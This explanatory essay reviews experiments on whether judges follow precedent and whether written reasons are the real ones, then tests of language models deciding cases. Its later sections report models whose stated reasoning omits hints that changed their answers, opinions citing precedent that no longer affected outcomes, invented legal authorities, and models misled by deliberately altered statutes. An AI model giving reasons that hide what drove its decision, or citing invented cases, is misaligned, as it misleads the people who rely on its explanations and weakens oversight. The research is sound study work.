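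The judges had respectable legal grounds for either following a precedent or declining to follow it. Five of the six who discussed the pro-defence precedent in the Serb's case declined to follow it, often because they considered the passage a dictum. All five who discussed the pro-prosecution precedent in the Serb's case followed it, but three of the six who discussed it in the Croat's case did not. These numbers are very small, and each opinion looks ordinary when read alone.

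The results fit the sceptical view, though they do not show that any judge was dishonest. A judge who found the Serb repellent may sincerely have thought the prosecution had the better argument. The experiment also can't show whether writing reasons reduced the influence of sympathy, because every judge had to write them. At most, it suggests that writing reasons did not remove that influence.

### Later tests of precedent and sympathy

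A later experiment with American judges did not find the same influence. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. They varied the law, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a rule or a standard. They detected no effect of sympathy, and found at best weak evidence that the law mattered or that rules constrained judges more than standards did. Each comparison had only about 30 judges on each side, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

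A review by Rachlinski and Wistrich also reports that judges rely heavily on intuition and rule more favourably for sympathetic litigants, although they sometimes avoid errors that other adults make. The effect of sympathy is probably real, but smaller than the 45-point gap between the generals suggests.

Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, extended the war crimes experiment to 299 judges in Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States, including most of the original American judges. Outside the United States, they gave some judges a much stronger precedent for the defence. They had based the experiment's case on a real one in which the tribunal acquitted the general, and the new precedent was that decision with the names changed.

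Judges upheld the conviction six percentage points less often with the stronger pro-defence precedent than with the one favouring the prosecution. The weaker pro-defence precedent made a difference of five points, and the choice of general nine. Any of these gaps could be due to chance, though the nine-point gap came close to statistical significance. An irrelevant number had a clearer effect. The instructions for entering a prison sentence gave an example of 10, 25 or 40 years, and judges who saw a higher number tended to choose longer sentences.

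Judges who mentioned the precedent in their reasons did not follow it much more than the other judges did. Among those who mentioned it, the differences between precedents rose to only ten or eleven points, which could still be due to chance. A citation is therefore poor evidence that the cited case affected the result.

Many American opinions discussed a precedent that had no visible effect on the decision. In China, the precedent may have affected decisions, but most judges left it out of their reasons. China's Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, apart from a small number of official "Guiding Cases". *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2019) reports that 32 of the 38 judges given one of the weak precedents upheld the conviction, but only four of the ten given the strong one did. The judges spent more than three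 times as long reading the precedent as reading the statute, yet only 14 of the 48 mentioned it in their reasons. The effect on decisions may be a fluke, because it depends on ten judges in one country out of seven, and in India every judge who received the strong precedent upheld the conviction.

These experiments probably understate the force of precedent in ordinary courts. The judges were deciding an unfamiliar kind of case for an imaginary tribunal, and no higher court could reverse them. Four-fifths of them upheld the conviction, most likely because the crimes were so grave. The precedents also came from the same court, so the experiments tested horizontal stare decisis. Spamann and colleagues point out that lower courts follow clear commands from higher courts. After the US Supreme Court recognised a right to same-sex marriage in 2015, for instance, every American court respected the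 decision. They think precedent has little effect mainly when a question is new and no earlier case is directly on point, but those are the cases in which courts add most of the detail to a standard.

### Writing before deciding

Liu's experiments come closer to testing whether writing changes the decision. In one of them, a poor man is taking his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle after her waters have broken. He hits someone, who spends 56 days in hospital and loses a lot of income. The law requires the rider to pay for all of it, which he can hardly afford. Liu had some judges write their reasons before deciding and others afterwards.

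| | Reasons first | Decision first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered full compensation | 24 of 37 (65%) | 14 of 44 (32%) |
| Average award (yuan) | 183,490 | 138,402 |
| Average confidence in the decision | 56% | 69% |

Judges who wrote first were twice as likely to apply the law in full, which supports the belief that writing disciplines a decision. But judges who decided first were more confident that they were right, which supports the sceptics. Liu suggests that they convinced themselves while defending a result they had already chosen. Writing may therefore restrain judges only if they start before they have made up their minds, and otherwise make them more confident in their decision.

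A court would find it hard to reproduce this effect. Liu's website could keep the decision page closed until a judge had submitted reasons, but no court can stop a judge from forming a view during the hearing. The experiment also tested only the order of writing and deciding, not the effect of writing reasons at all, because both groups wrote them. The judges were on average 32 years old, came from one Chinese province and were attending a class in academic writing, so they may have been unusually responsive to a writing task. And following the law more closely isn't always an improvement, since some people would think the rider deserved leniency.

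Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested whether writing reasons makes judges less influenced by dislike of a defendant. Liu gave some judges information meant to make them dislike the defendant. It influenced judges who wrote their reasons first significantly less than those who decided right away. But making judges wait and think had a similar benefit, so much of the improvement may come from slowing down. Liu also tried delegating the writing, as many judges do when law clerks draft their opinions, and found that this reinforced bias. A published opinion usually does not show who wrote the first draft, or whether the judge had already settled on the result by then.

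Other experiments in the dissertation also suggest that the content of the reasons may not be what matters. Judges made less impulsive decisions when they read arguments in more formal legal language. In a separate experiment, they did so after answering a difficult question about a legal definition unrelated to the case.

In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) confirmed through experiments with Chinese judges that nonlegal factors could influence them. Liu and Li then showed that judges may use a range of legal techniques to justify the resulting biased decisions.

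### When people expect to justify themselves

Psychologists have studied a related question under the name *accountability*, the expectation that one may have to justify a judgment to somebody else. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in 1999 and concluded that accountability helps only under certain conditions. People are most likely to examine their own thinking if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and how people reached their judgment. People tend to move towards what they know the audience wants, and to defend a position they have already committed to.

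That last finding fits Liu's motorcycle case. The other conditions suggest that a duty to give reasons will work better in some courts than in others. Trial judges know in advance that expert appeals judges may read their opinions. But they often know what those judges think, which may encourage them to write what will survive an appeal.

The experimental results are mixed. Liu cites a 1998 study by Lerner and colleagues as evidence that having to explain a judgment can reduce the effect of irrelevant factors, and a 2004 study by Michael Norton and colleagues as evidence that it doesn't always do so. Norton's team asked men to choose between male and female applicants for a construction job. The participants tended to prefer the man, and gave more weight to education or experience depending on which he had more of. The American judges who followed one weak precedent and dismissed another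 were similarly free to choose what to give weight to.

Publicity had no detectable effect in Liu's work. Liu told some judges that law students at Peking University would discuss their decisions, and those judges decided much as the others did. Only 52 judges completed this experiment, and the students would not have known whose decisions they were reading. The judges in the war crimes experiments were anonymous too. Real opinions usually carry a judge's name, which might make judges more careful.

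Much of the research on accountability uses students or other lay people, who can be poor substitutes for judges. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the same case to 31 federal judges and 91 students from elite American law schools. The judges' decisions were strongly associated with sympathy but not with the law, while the reverse was true of the students' decisions.

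### Appeals and later cases

None of these experiments measured whether appeals courts catch more errors when lower courts give reasons, but the American war crimes experiment happens to provide some evidence. Three of the 32 judges seem to have pressed the wrong button, because the reasons they wrote support the opposite result. Correcting those entries would reduce the gap between the generals from about 45 points to about 40. Another judge wrote that the tribunal's statute requires specific direction, but the statute does not define aiding and abetting. An appeals court could have found any of these mistakes by reading the reasons.

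Spamann and Klöhn could detect the influence of sympathy only because they gave many judges the same case with different defendants. A single opinion that upholds a Serbian defendant's conviction because specific direction is not required contains no sign that its author might have acquitted a Croatian one.

The effect of reasons on later cases is harder to isolate. The war crimes experiments tested whether an earlier decision influences a later judge, but every precedent came with full reasons, so the results cannot show how much the reasons added. The experiments also did not test Schauer's claim that giving a reason commits a judge in later cases, since each judge decided only one case.

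In *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) designed four experiments to test whether having to give reasons makes people less willing to depart from a formal rule when the rule seems unfair in the case at hand. No earlier study had tested this, they write, although Liu's motorcycle case comes close. They also asked whether bending a rule in a hard case affects the decision in the next easy one, whether a strict decision in an easy case affects the next hard one, and how giving reasons influences both effects.

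Suppose the law in Marlow requires a hearing within seven days, and a judge excuses the police for missing the deadline because of a flood. The next judge might then excuse a delay that had no good cause. Written reasons could prevent this by making clear that the excuse depended on the flood. But they could also make it more likely by supplying a phrase, such as "practical difficulties", that later judges can stretch to cover other delays.

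In *A Randomized Field Experiment on Wikipedia's Influence on Judges' Legal Reasoning* (2022), law students wrote Wikipedia articles about decided cases. The articles led judges to cite those cases more often and affected the wording of their opinions. This is good evidence that what judges read about a case can influence their citations and language, but weaker evidence that it changes who wins, because the American judges in the war crimes experiment discussed precedents at length without any visible effect on the result.

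## Do AI models follow precedent, and are their stated reasons the real ones?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can decide a case and write an opinion that cites precedents. Researchers can give a model the same case hundreds of times and change one detail, which would be impractical with judges. They can then measure which details affect the result and check whether the model's opinion mentions them.

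### The war crimes case again

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the war crimes experiment with GPT-4o, at the time the most advanced model from the company OpenAI. (This is Eric Posner, a law professor, not the judge Richard Posner.) The model received the agreed facts, both sides' briefs, the statute, the trial judgment and one of the two weak precedents. The judgment and the precedent were too long for it, so it first summarised them and then worked from the summaries. Posner and Saran's published version of *Judge AI* (2026) covers 100 decisions, 25 for each combination of precedent and general:

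| What GPT-4o received | Upheld the conviction |
|---|---|
| Precedent favouring the prosecution | 98% |
| Precedent favouring the defence | 76% |
| Sympathetic general | 90% |
| Unsympathetic general | 84% |

The precedent clearly affected GPT-4o's decisions. The difference between its decisions for the generals could be due to chance, and it ran in the opposite direction from the judges'. The model and the judges disagreed most when the precedent favoured the prosecution and the general was sympathetic. In that condition, GPT-4o upheld the conviction all 25 times, while most of the judges reversed it.

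GPT-4o's results were close to those of the law students who had decided the same case. Posner and Saran consider this a bad sign, because anyone who thinks the model judged better than the judges must think the same of the students. But students could be better than judges at ignoring a defendant's character and still lack the experience that other cases require. The hundred runs also aren't equivalent to a hundred judges, since they differ only because of randomness in how the model generates text.

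Posner and Saran then repeated the experiment with other models and at different settings of *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is. In 12 of 14 repetitions, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. The resemblance is loose, since the rates for Google's Gemini 3 Pro still differed from the students' by about 33 percentage points on average.

Precedent had the expected effect in 13 of the 14 repetitions. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0.7, where a precedent for the prosecution made the model less likely to uphold the conviction, although the same precedent made it more likely to do so at a temperature of 1.0. Someone who changed the temperature for an unrelated reason could have reversed the effect of precedent without noticing.

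Sympathy also had an effect in some repetitions. Meta's Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic general at both temperatures, and GPT-4.1 did so at one. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the sympathetic general more harshly at one temperature. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed subtle cues because it worked from summaries. That seems doubtful, since the details about the generals' characters appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

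### A rule and a standard

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested whether a model treats a rule differently from a standard. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the car accident case that 61 federal judges had decided in a study by Klerman and Spamann. In the case, a passenger is severely injured while a friend is driving. A court has valued her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law would cap that amount at $250,000, and Nebraska law would not. The accident happened in one of these states, both friends lived in the other, and the judge must decide which state's law applies.

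In half of the versions, the case is before a court in Wyoming, where a rule requires the court to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In the other half, the court is in South Dakota, where a standard requires it to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann designed the case so that the right answer under the standard was the law of the state where both friends lived.

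Posner and Saran ran each of the eight versions 25 times. GPT-5 gave the answer that the designers considered correct in all 200 runs.

| Decider | Followed the law, as the designers understood it |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

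GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the state where the friends lived, even when a clear rule required the other state's law, so it was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run. Its opinions under the standard would have looked sound to anyone who had not seen its decisions under the rule.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since released stronger ones. The perfect scores also come from eight versions of a single dispute, so they are weak evidence about how GPT-5 would decide other kinds of cases.

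The 52 percent figure may make the judges look more lawless than they were. Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard had only one right answer. It tells courts to consider where the injury happened, where the careless conduct happened, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. An official comment describes a shared home state only as "likely" to have the most significant relationship. Two South Dakota precedents applied the law of the shared home state, but a lawyer could distinguish them because the events in those cases were spread over several states. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place there, which was not an error if the standard allowed that choice.

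Many of the judges also seem to have disliked the cap. They applied it in 31 percent of cases, when they should have applied it in 46 percent by the designers' reading of the law. The shortfall was 8 percentage points under the rule and 17 under the standard, as one would expect if judges used the standard's flexibility to compensate a badly injured woman in full. In 2019, after the judges had taken part, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the real cap as unconstitutional. GPT-4o and both Llama models also tended to avoid the cap, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not.

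### Is strictness a merit?

GPT-5 chose the law of the shared home state in all 100 of its South Dakota runs. It may have weighed the four considerations each time and reached the same result because the facts hardly varied. Or it may have treated the official comment as a rule that the law of the shared home state always applies. If so, it converted a standard into a rule without any court deciding to do that.

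Strictness is a merit when the law is a rule. If Marlow requires a hearing within seven days, an owner whose hearing comes on the eighth should win whether or not the decider likes them. Posner and Saran mention a 2018 study of bail in New York, where the law allowed judges to consider only whether a defendant would flee. A statistical model that predicted flight could have cut the number of people in jail by 41.9 percent without increasing crime, partly because judges were also considering factors the law excluded.

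Under a standard, however, a decider who ignores unusual circumstances isn't being faithful to the law. A judge who overlooked the speeding doctor's emergency, for example, would misapply the word "unreasonable". Posner and Saran's experiments are little evidence of how models handle such facts. The details about the generals and the friends were legally irrelevant, so ignoring them was correct under both rules and standards.

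Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested this more directly in six experiments on how deciders balance a legal rule against justice in the particular case. Using short invented cases, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, and collected about 50,000 decisions. The people balanced the two considerations, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice.

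The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for a party or to predict what a judge would do, but they remained far more rigid than people. Whoever writes an AI enforcer's instructions would therefore have great power, since a few words could set the balance between rule and fairness in every case at once. Judges also receive instructions from higher courts, but tend to apply them less uniformly.

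Katz and Zamir also found that giving the models precedents, or requiring them to state reasons, had little effect on their answers. The result on precedent seems to conflict with the war crimes experiment, where precedent changed GPT-4o's decisions. The difference may be that the war crimes precedent helped to establish what the law was, whereas an earlier case may add little when the model already has a rule to apply. Liu's judges decided differently when they had to write first, but Katz and Zamir's results give little ground to expect that requiring reasons would change a model's decision. The written reasons might still help the losing party and later deciders.

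The models' decisions also varied much less than people's, so two defendants with the same facts would get the same result more often from one model than from the bail magistrates in Harris County. But different models can disagree widely. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* asked five of them whether a party should break a contract to take a better offer if it can fully compensate the other side. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, Gemini Pro 71.3 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 percent of the time. The models were giving business advice rather than judging cases, but an agency that replaced one model with another might still change the results of thousands of cases overnight, without anybody overruling a precedent.

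### Telling cases apart

The models in the war crimes experiment had only one precedent, and both sides' lawyers had explained what they thought it meant. A decider with many precedents also has to judge which differences between cases matter. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, first posted in October 2025, tested this skill with pairs of computer-generated trade secret cases, each containing four of CATO's 26 factors.

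The test treats a difference as *significant* if nothing else in the new case makes up for it. Suppose that another car owner in Marlow, unlike Ames, does not earn a living from the car. That is a difference in the government's favour. But if she needs the car to take her son to dialysis, her lawyer can play the difference down, because both facts show serious hardship. If she has no comparable need, the difference is significant. The models had three tasks:

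1. List every difference that weakens the comparison with the precedent.
2. Take one difference and work out whether a lawyer could emphasise it or play it down. This requires a chart of which facts support which broader concerns, and a fact that supports a concern only weakly doesn't count if a strong fact points the other way.
3. List all the significant differences.

The test covered six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Qwen3, with 253 items for each task. The models did well on the first task, scored between 65 and 92 percent on the second, and scored between 11 and 34 percent on the third. They also produced more reasoning for the items they got wrong than for those they got right.

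The third task was graded strictly, and a list with one missing item scored zero. It also rewarded the exact application of fixed rules, which the program that supplied the correct answers could do without a language model. Newer models may well score much higher on a task like this. In the meantime, an AI enforcer could leave the comparison to such a program once somebody had recorded the factors. The test did not cover the harder question of whether a new kind of fact should count as a factor at all.

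A decider must also know whether a precedent is still good law. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" when a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025), Zhang, Savelka and Ashley tested models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which one overruled the other. The models did worse with older cases than with modern ones. On open-ended questions, they sometimes gave impossible answers in which the overruling decision came before the one it overruled.

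### Law that somebody has altered

A model can look up the current law instead of relying on memory, but its decision then depends on the documents it finds. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, tested this dependence with 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU legal act affected another, for instance whether a regulation had repealed an earlier one or extended its validity. The models answered without documents, with the real texts, and with texts that the researchers had altered to point towards a wrong answer. The researchers changed details such as dates, exceptions or the relationship between two provisions. The instructions allowed the models to disregard any text that seemed misleading.

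| Model | No documents | Real documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |

With altered documents, three of these models scored below the 25 percent expected from random guessing among four answers, because the alterations steered them towards particular mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored more than 56 percentage points lower than it did from memory, so the altered texts must have caused it to miss many questions it could otherwise answer correctly.

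Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models are more deferential in law than in medicine, and that larger models are more deferential than smaller ones. Their figures only partly support these conclusions. Four of the seven models they tested did worse with altered medical texts than with altered legal ones. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller models, resisted the altered texts best, but Qwen-3 8B resisted them slightly better than its smaller 4B version.

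Trusting the text of a regulation over one's memory may also be reasonable. A skilfully altered statute might mislead a human judge too, although the other side's lawyer would have a strong reason to catch the change. The results are most worrying for an AI enforcer that relies on one party to supply the text of the law. All seven models were available by 2025, and the questions concerned legislation, so the scores may not apply to newer models or to case law.

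### Testing whether a reason is real

Researchers usually test whether a reason is faithful by changing something in the input. If the change alters the decision, a faithful explanation should mention it. If an explanation relies on a fact, removing or reversing that fact should at least sometimes alter the decision.

Chen, Benton and colleagues, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, used the first method in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, the reasoning argued for the answer without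 mentioning the hint.

*Judge AI* contains similar evidence from a legal case. In the main experiment, Posner and Saran found that GPT-4o mentioned precedent in 99 percent of its opinions and that precedent affected its decisions. They then told the model that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. The two generals still got similar results, but precedent no longer affected the decisions, even though GPT-4o still mentioned it in 89 percent of its opinions.

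Some of those opinions may have cited the precedent to disagree with it, which would be honest. But a reader who saw only the opinions could not have known that precedent had stopped affecting the results. The federal judges' opinions had the same weakness, since most discussed a precedent that had no detectable effect.

In another variation, the model acted as a legal scholar who had to say whether the trial court was right. In this role, the general's character affected its answers, and it was more likely to approve the conviction of the sympathetic general. The judges tended to do the opposite, although Posner and Saran describe the result as bringing the model closer to them. None of the model's explanations mentioned sympathy.

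A third variation changed the reasons without changing the decision. Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide like a *legal realist*, someone who thinks judges do and should consider the practical and moral effects of their decisions. They gave it the case with the sympathetic general and the precedent for the prosecution, in which it had always upheld the conviction. It upheld the conviction again, but now wrote about the realities of modern warfare and the need to hold accountable those who enable crimes from a distance. This makes it hard to believe that either set of reasons produced the decision.

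The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner said of AI systems, in an April 2026 lecture, that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions". He also suggested that models learn from published opinions an official story of law in which judges simply apply rules. If judges leave their real motives out of their opinions, a model trained on those opinions learns to write the same way.

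Posner and Saran found that none of GPT-4o's opinions supported the opposite result from the one the model had chosen, a mistake that three of the judges had made.

Researchers may eventually be able to check reasons by looking inside a model. Zhang and Ashley found that a single internal feature, a pattern of activity that a program can measure, was often enough to tell whether a passage contained a particular trade secret factor. But in one of their three models, the same feature responded both to information a competitor *could* work out by taking a product apart and to information a competitor *had* worked out that way, and a court might treat those facts very differently.

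Zhang and Ashley also didn't test whether the models use these features to make decisions. Testing this would require suppressing a feature and checking whether the decision changes. Suppose a model ruled for a company "because it took security measures". If it still ruled that way after researchers suppressed everything in the model that represents security measures, the stated reason would look false. The models they studied were also small, with at most eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

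The simpler method of reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers may become less useful. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

An unfaithful reason could still work as a precedent, as Schauer argued about judges, if later decisions followed it. But a model's next decision will depend on whatever influenced the first one. If GPT-4o had been deciding a series of appeals as a scholar, its opinions would all have discussed the law of aiding and abetting, but its decisions would have depended partly on the generals' characters. Changing the general and running the same case again would expose the influence. That is much easier with a model than with a judge, as long as somebody other than the enforcer's operator can run the test.

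### Invented authorities

A citation can also be false simply because the case it names does not exist. Language models sometimes invent cases, and courts have imposed sanctions over filings that cite them. Invented authorities have also appeared in decisions. In April 2026, in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, a court annulled an arbitral award that rested on them. ARIHQ is an association of residential care providers in Quebec, and Santé Québec is the province's public health agency.

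An arbitrator is a private decision-maker whom the parties agree to use instead of a court, and courts generally do not annul an award merely because the arbitrator misread the law. Invented authorities are a different problem from a misreading, because the losing side has no real text whose meaning it can dispute. They are also much easier to detect than most unfaithful reasons, because anyone with access to a legal database can find out that a case does not exist, while looking up a real case does not show whether it affected the award.

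## What has been built to make AI decide from past cases?

One way to stop a model from inventing precedents is to supply real ones. A language model normally keeps no record of the cases it has decided, so somebody has to store earlier decisions, find the relevant ones and give them to the model for each new case. Researchers have built several systems that do this, mostly for small disputes such as whether to delete a comment or refund a purchase. Other researchers have tried to get consistent decisions from written principles alone.

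### A stock of cases

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed a collection of cases that would show a chatbot how to answer difficult questions. They tried the early steps on legal advice, starting with 33 questions, many from a Reddit forum for legal help. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks what the company's legal strategy should be.

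Twenty legal experts then met in six online workshops. They considered five kinds of answer, ranging from a warning that the question breaks the chatbot's rules to detailed advice that cites specific laws. They explained which answers they would accept and which facts mattered. For the game company, the relevant facts included whether children play the games and which states the company operates in. Such facts serve the same purpose as the factors in Horty's models, except that the experts chose them before anyone had decided a case.

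OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote new versions of each question by changing one fact at a time. In three versions of the game company's question, the advertisers collect no data, collect data separately, or collect data and share it with the company. Members of the public would then rate each kind of answer for appropriateness and possible harm, and could correct the invented details. A finished entry would contain the question and these ratings, and a chatbot could consult it when asked a similar question.

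A court can go years without ruling on a particular point because it has to wait for somebody to sue. A repository could fill such gaps in an afternoon. For instance, GPT-4 could write versions of Ames's case in which he waits five, six or seven days. But the people in an invented case have nothing real at stake, such as a taxi, and no lawyer to point out a fact that everyone else has missed. Feng and colleagues described a process but did not test whether it improves a chatbot's answers.

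### Guidelines or precedents?

A comparison of the two came from Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, which they first posted in 2023. Their method has three steps:

1. A program converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the 15 past cases closest to the new one.
2. A person or a language model marks each of these as a precedent or as not applicable.
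3. The outcomes of the marked precedents determine the decision.

Chen and Zhang tested the method on two tasks. Members of three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments, and two other groups rated how toxic social media posts were on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a decision as accurate if it matched what the community or group had decided. The table gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from using precedents instead of written guidelines.

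| Group | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus forum | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Games forum | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| "Am I the Asshole" forum | 3.3 (could be chance) | 10.6 (could be chance) |
| People who had seen toxic posts | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| People who had seen them and been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |

These are large gains, but the scoring favours precedents. A community's past decisions reflect habits that its moderators never wrote down, so they are a better guide than the guidelines to what the moderators did. If the moderators had removed comments unfairly, the method would have copied the unfairness and still scored well. The experiment is good evidence that cases convey a group's practice better than its guidelines do, but it does not show whether the practice is good.

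After marking the precedents, each person also made a free decision that did not have to follow them. In four of the five groups, these free decisions were not detectably better than decisions from guidelines. Reading similar cases was apparently not enough in these groups, and people matched the community's practice better only when the precedents they had chosen determined the outcome. The exception was the "Am I the Asshole" forum, where free decisions beat the guidelines by 20 points. Chen and Zhang suspect that this forum differed because its moderators tolerated doubtful posts. They did not test free decisions with the language model because all the precedents together would not fit into its input.

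"Binding" means less here than in a court. A decider can avoid any precedent by marking it not applicable, without saying why. Chen and Zhang left out explanations to save work. The method also treats every past outcome as correct and has no procedure for overruling one.

### Guidelines from 17-person juries

In *CyberJurors*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to imitate the juries that settle disputes on a second-hand shopping platform. In each case, seventeen anonymous users look at the buyer's and seller's evidence, vote and give their reasons, and the side with more votes wins. The researchers collected 6,000 of these disputes, with an average of 14 images each, and used about half as a source of precedents.

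For each past dispute, a language model reads the evidence and the jurors' reasons and writes two to four general guidelines. For example, a "non-returnable" clause is generally invalid if the product has significant defects that the seller didn't disclose. When the system adds another dispute, it first retrieves the guidelines from similar disputes so that the new guidelines take account of them. The new guidelines add to the older ones without changing them, much as lower courts add detail to a standard. Sun and colleagues describe no way to withdraw a guideline that turns out to be wrong.

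To decide a new dispute, the system finds the most similar past disputes and their guidelines. It then runs the same Google model as 17 simulated jurors with different invented personalities. Each juror receives the three guidelines that best match its personality, so two jurors can work from different guidelines in the same case, whereas a precedent binds every judge on a panel. The jurors exchange arguments for up to three rounds and then vote, and a summary of their arguments becomes the explanation of the verdict.

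The system agreed with the human jury in 72.9 percent of 2,005 test disputes, and the best single model, Gemini 3 Pro, agreed in 63.5 percent. Sellers won 62.7 percent of the disputes, so a program that always chose the seller would have done nearly as well as Gemini 3 Pro and better than most of the other models, which tended to favour buyers. The volunteers who supplied the disputes agreed with the final verdict about 80 percent of the time, though their own votes counted towards that verdict.

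Precedents were responsible for a small part of the improvement. In a separate set of disputes, Sun and colleagues added one component at a time:

| What the system had | Agreement with the human jury |
|---|---|
| The model alone | 54.2% |
| Fixed written rules | 58.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 64.1% |
| Repeated searches of the evidence | 67.3% |
| Discussion among 17 jurors | 70.2% |
| Guidelines from precedents | 72.5% |

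The precedents added 2.3 points, about half as much as the written rules. This may understate their value, since they were added last, when the system already got the easier cases right. They did not help it predict how the 17 votes would split, and its typical error on that task rose very slightly.

### Principles without cases

Developers more often guide models with written principles than with past cases. In *Constitutional AI*, a training method from Anthropic, a model criticises and compares answers against a list of principles, and developers use its judgments in training. Most of the principles are standards, such as preferring the answer that is "less risky for humanity in the long run".

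In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured how much models disagree when they apply written principles. They reworded 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 list as rules and asked five models whether chatbot answers from real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that answers must show a desire solely for humanity's benefit, at least one disagreed in more than 85 percent of them.

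To score the disagreement about an answer, they used *entropy*. If *p* is the share of interpreters who think the answer complies, the score is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

The score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the interpreters divide equally. A four-to-one vote scores 0.72 and a three-to-two vote 0.97.

He and colleagues first tried to reduce disagreement by telling the models how to interpret the rules. They wrote 12 instructions modelled on the methods judges use to read statutes, such as keeping narrowly to the words or reading them broadly in light of their purpose. All five models received the same instruction and applied it to 5,000 conversations under the five most disputed rules. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instruction. How much the instructions helped depended on the rule, and only a few helped with the rule about humanity's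 benefit.

The researchers also tried rewriting the rules. This time a single model read each rule under all 12 instructions, which gave 12 interpretations to compare. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and the researchers looked for those that produced the least disagreement. One version also penalised large edits. The table paraphrases the five rules they rewrote and gives the average scores over the 5,000 conversations.

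| Original rule | Rewritten rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, speech and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
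| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first three changes turn a duty to do something into a ban, which probably explains much of their success. Few of the conversations can have involved torture. Interpreters could disagree about whether a cake recipe complied with the original rule to oppose torture, but it plainly complies with a rule against promoting it. Most of the seven people who reviewed the selected rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning, but a chatbot that stayed neutral while a user praised slavery would break the old rule and might well satisfy the new one.

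The two rules about humanity are harder to explain, because the new wording seems about as vague as the old. The lower scores may reflect how one model responds to particular phrases. He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent judgments do not guarantee that a rule still means what its writers intended.

Rewriting rules this way is a very fast form of rulification. The California Supreme Court took 21 years to turn the considerations in *Dillon* into requirements, and it had to publish an opinion explaining why Maria Thing lost. The rewriting procedure needs no dispute, and it selects a wording only because it scored better.

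### An old argument about judges

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that developers who choose between principles and cases are repeating a debate from legal philosophy. Ronald Dworkin thought that when several readings of the law fit past decisions, a judge should choose the one that shows the law as a whole in its best moral light. Cass Sunstein preferred reasoning from one case to another, because people can often agree on a result without agreeing on a theory. For example, they may agree for different reasons that online services should treat children differently from adults.

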